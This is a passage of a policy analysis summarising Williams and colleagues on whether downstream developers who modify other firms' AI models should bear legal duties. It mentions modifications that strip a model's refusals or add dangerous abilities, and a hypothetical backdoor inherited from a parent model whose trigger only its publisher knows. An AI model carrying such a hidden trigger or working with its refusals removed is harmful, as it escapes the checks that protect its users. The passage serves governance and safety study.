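Williams and colleagues consider whether the law should place more duties on downstream developers, their term for anyone who modifies another company's model. The main argument in favour is that these developers can undo what the law requires of the original publisher. They could remove a model's refusals or give it dangerous new abilities, on purpose or by accident. The publisher cannot foresee every modification, so rules that bind only the publisher will not cover all of the risk.

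There are also strong practical arguments against placing legal duties on downstream developers. These developers range from individuals to large corporations, are spread around the world and keep growing in number. Rules that suit a large company could stop a small one from working at all. Many downstream developers also lack the access or information needed to assess the parent model.

Placing the duties on the original publisher instead would keep the number of regulated companies small, but publishers might respond by restricting useful modifications, and a regulator could do little if the publishers' safeguards failed. Governments could also rely on voluntary guidance and clearer liability rules, though these may not be enough. Williams and colleagues recommend that governments issue guidance, address modification risks in any rules for original publishers, and prepare targeted duties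 for downstream developers in case those developers can still raise risk to an unacceptable level.

They mainly address risk that the downstream developer adds. An inherited flaw comes from the parent model, whose publisher is often the first to learn of it. Requiring the hospital supplier to test Clinic for a backdoor would achieve little unless Heron's publisher had disclosed the trigger, so a duty to inform would have to come before a duty to test. The supplier could more easily meet a narrower duty to name Clinic's parent and provide a working contact address. Either Heron's publisher or the hospital could then link a flaw in Heron to Clinic. This duty would be hard to enforce against an anonymous volunteer, but a registry could ask for the parent's name and a contact address when the volunteer uploads the model.
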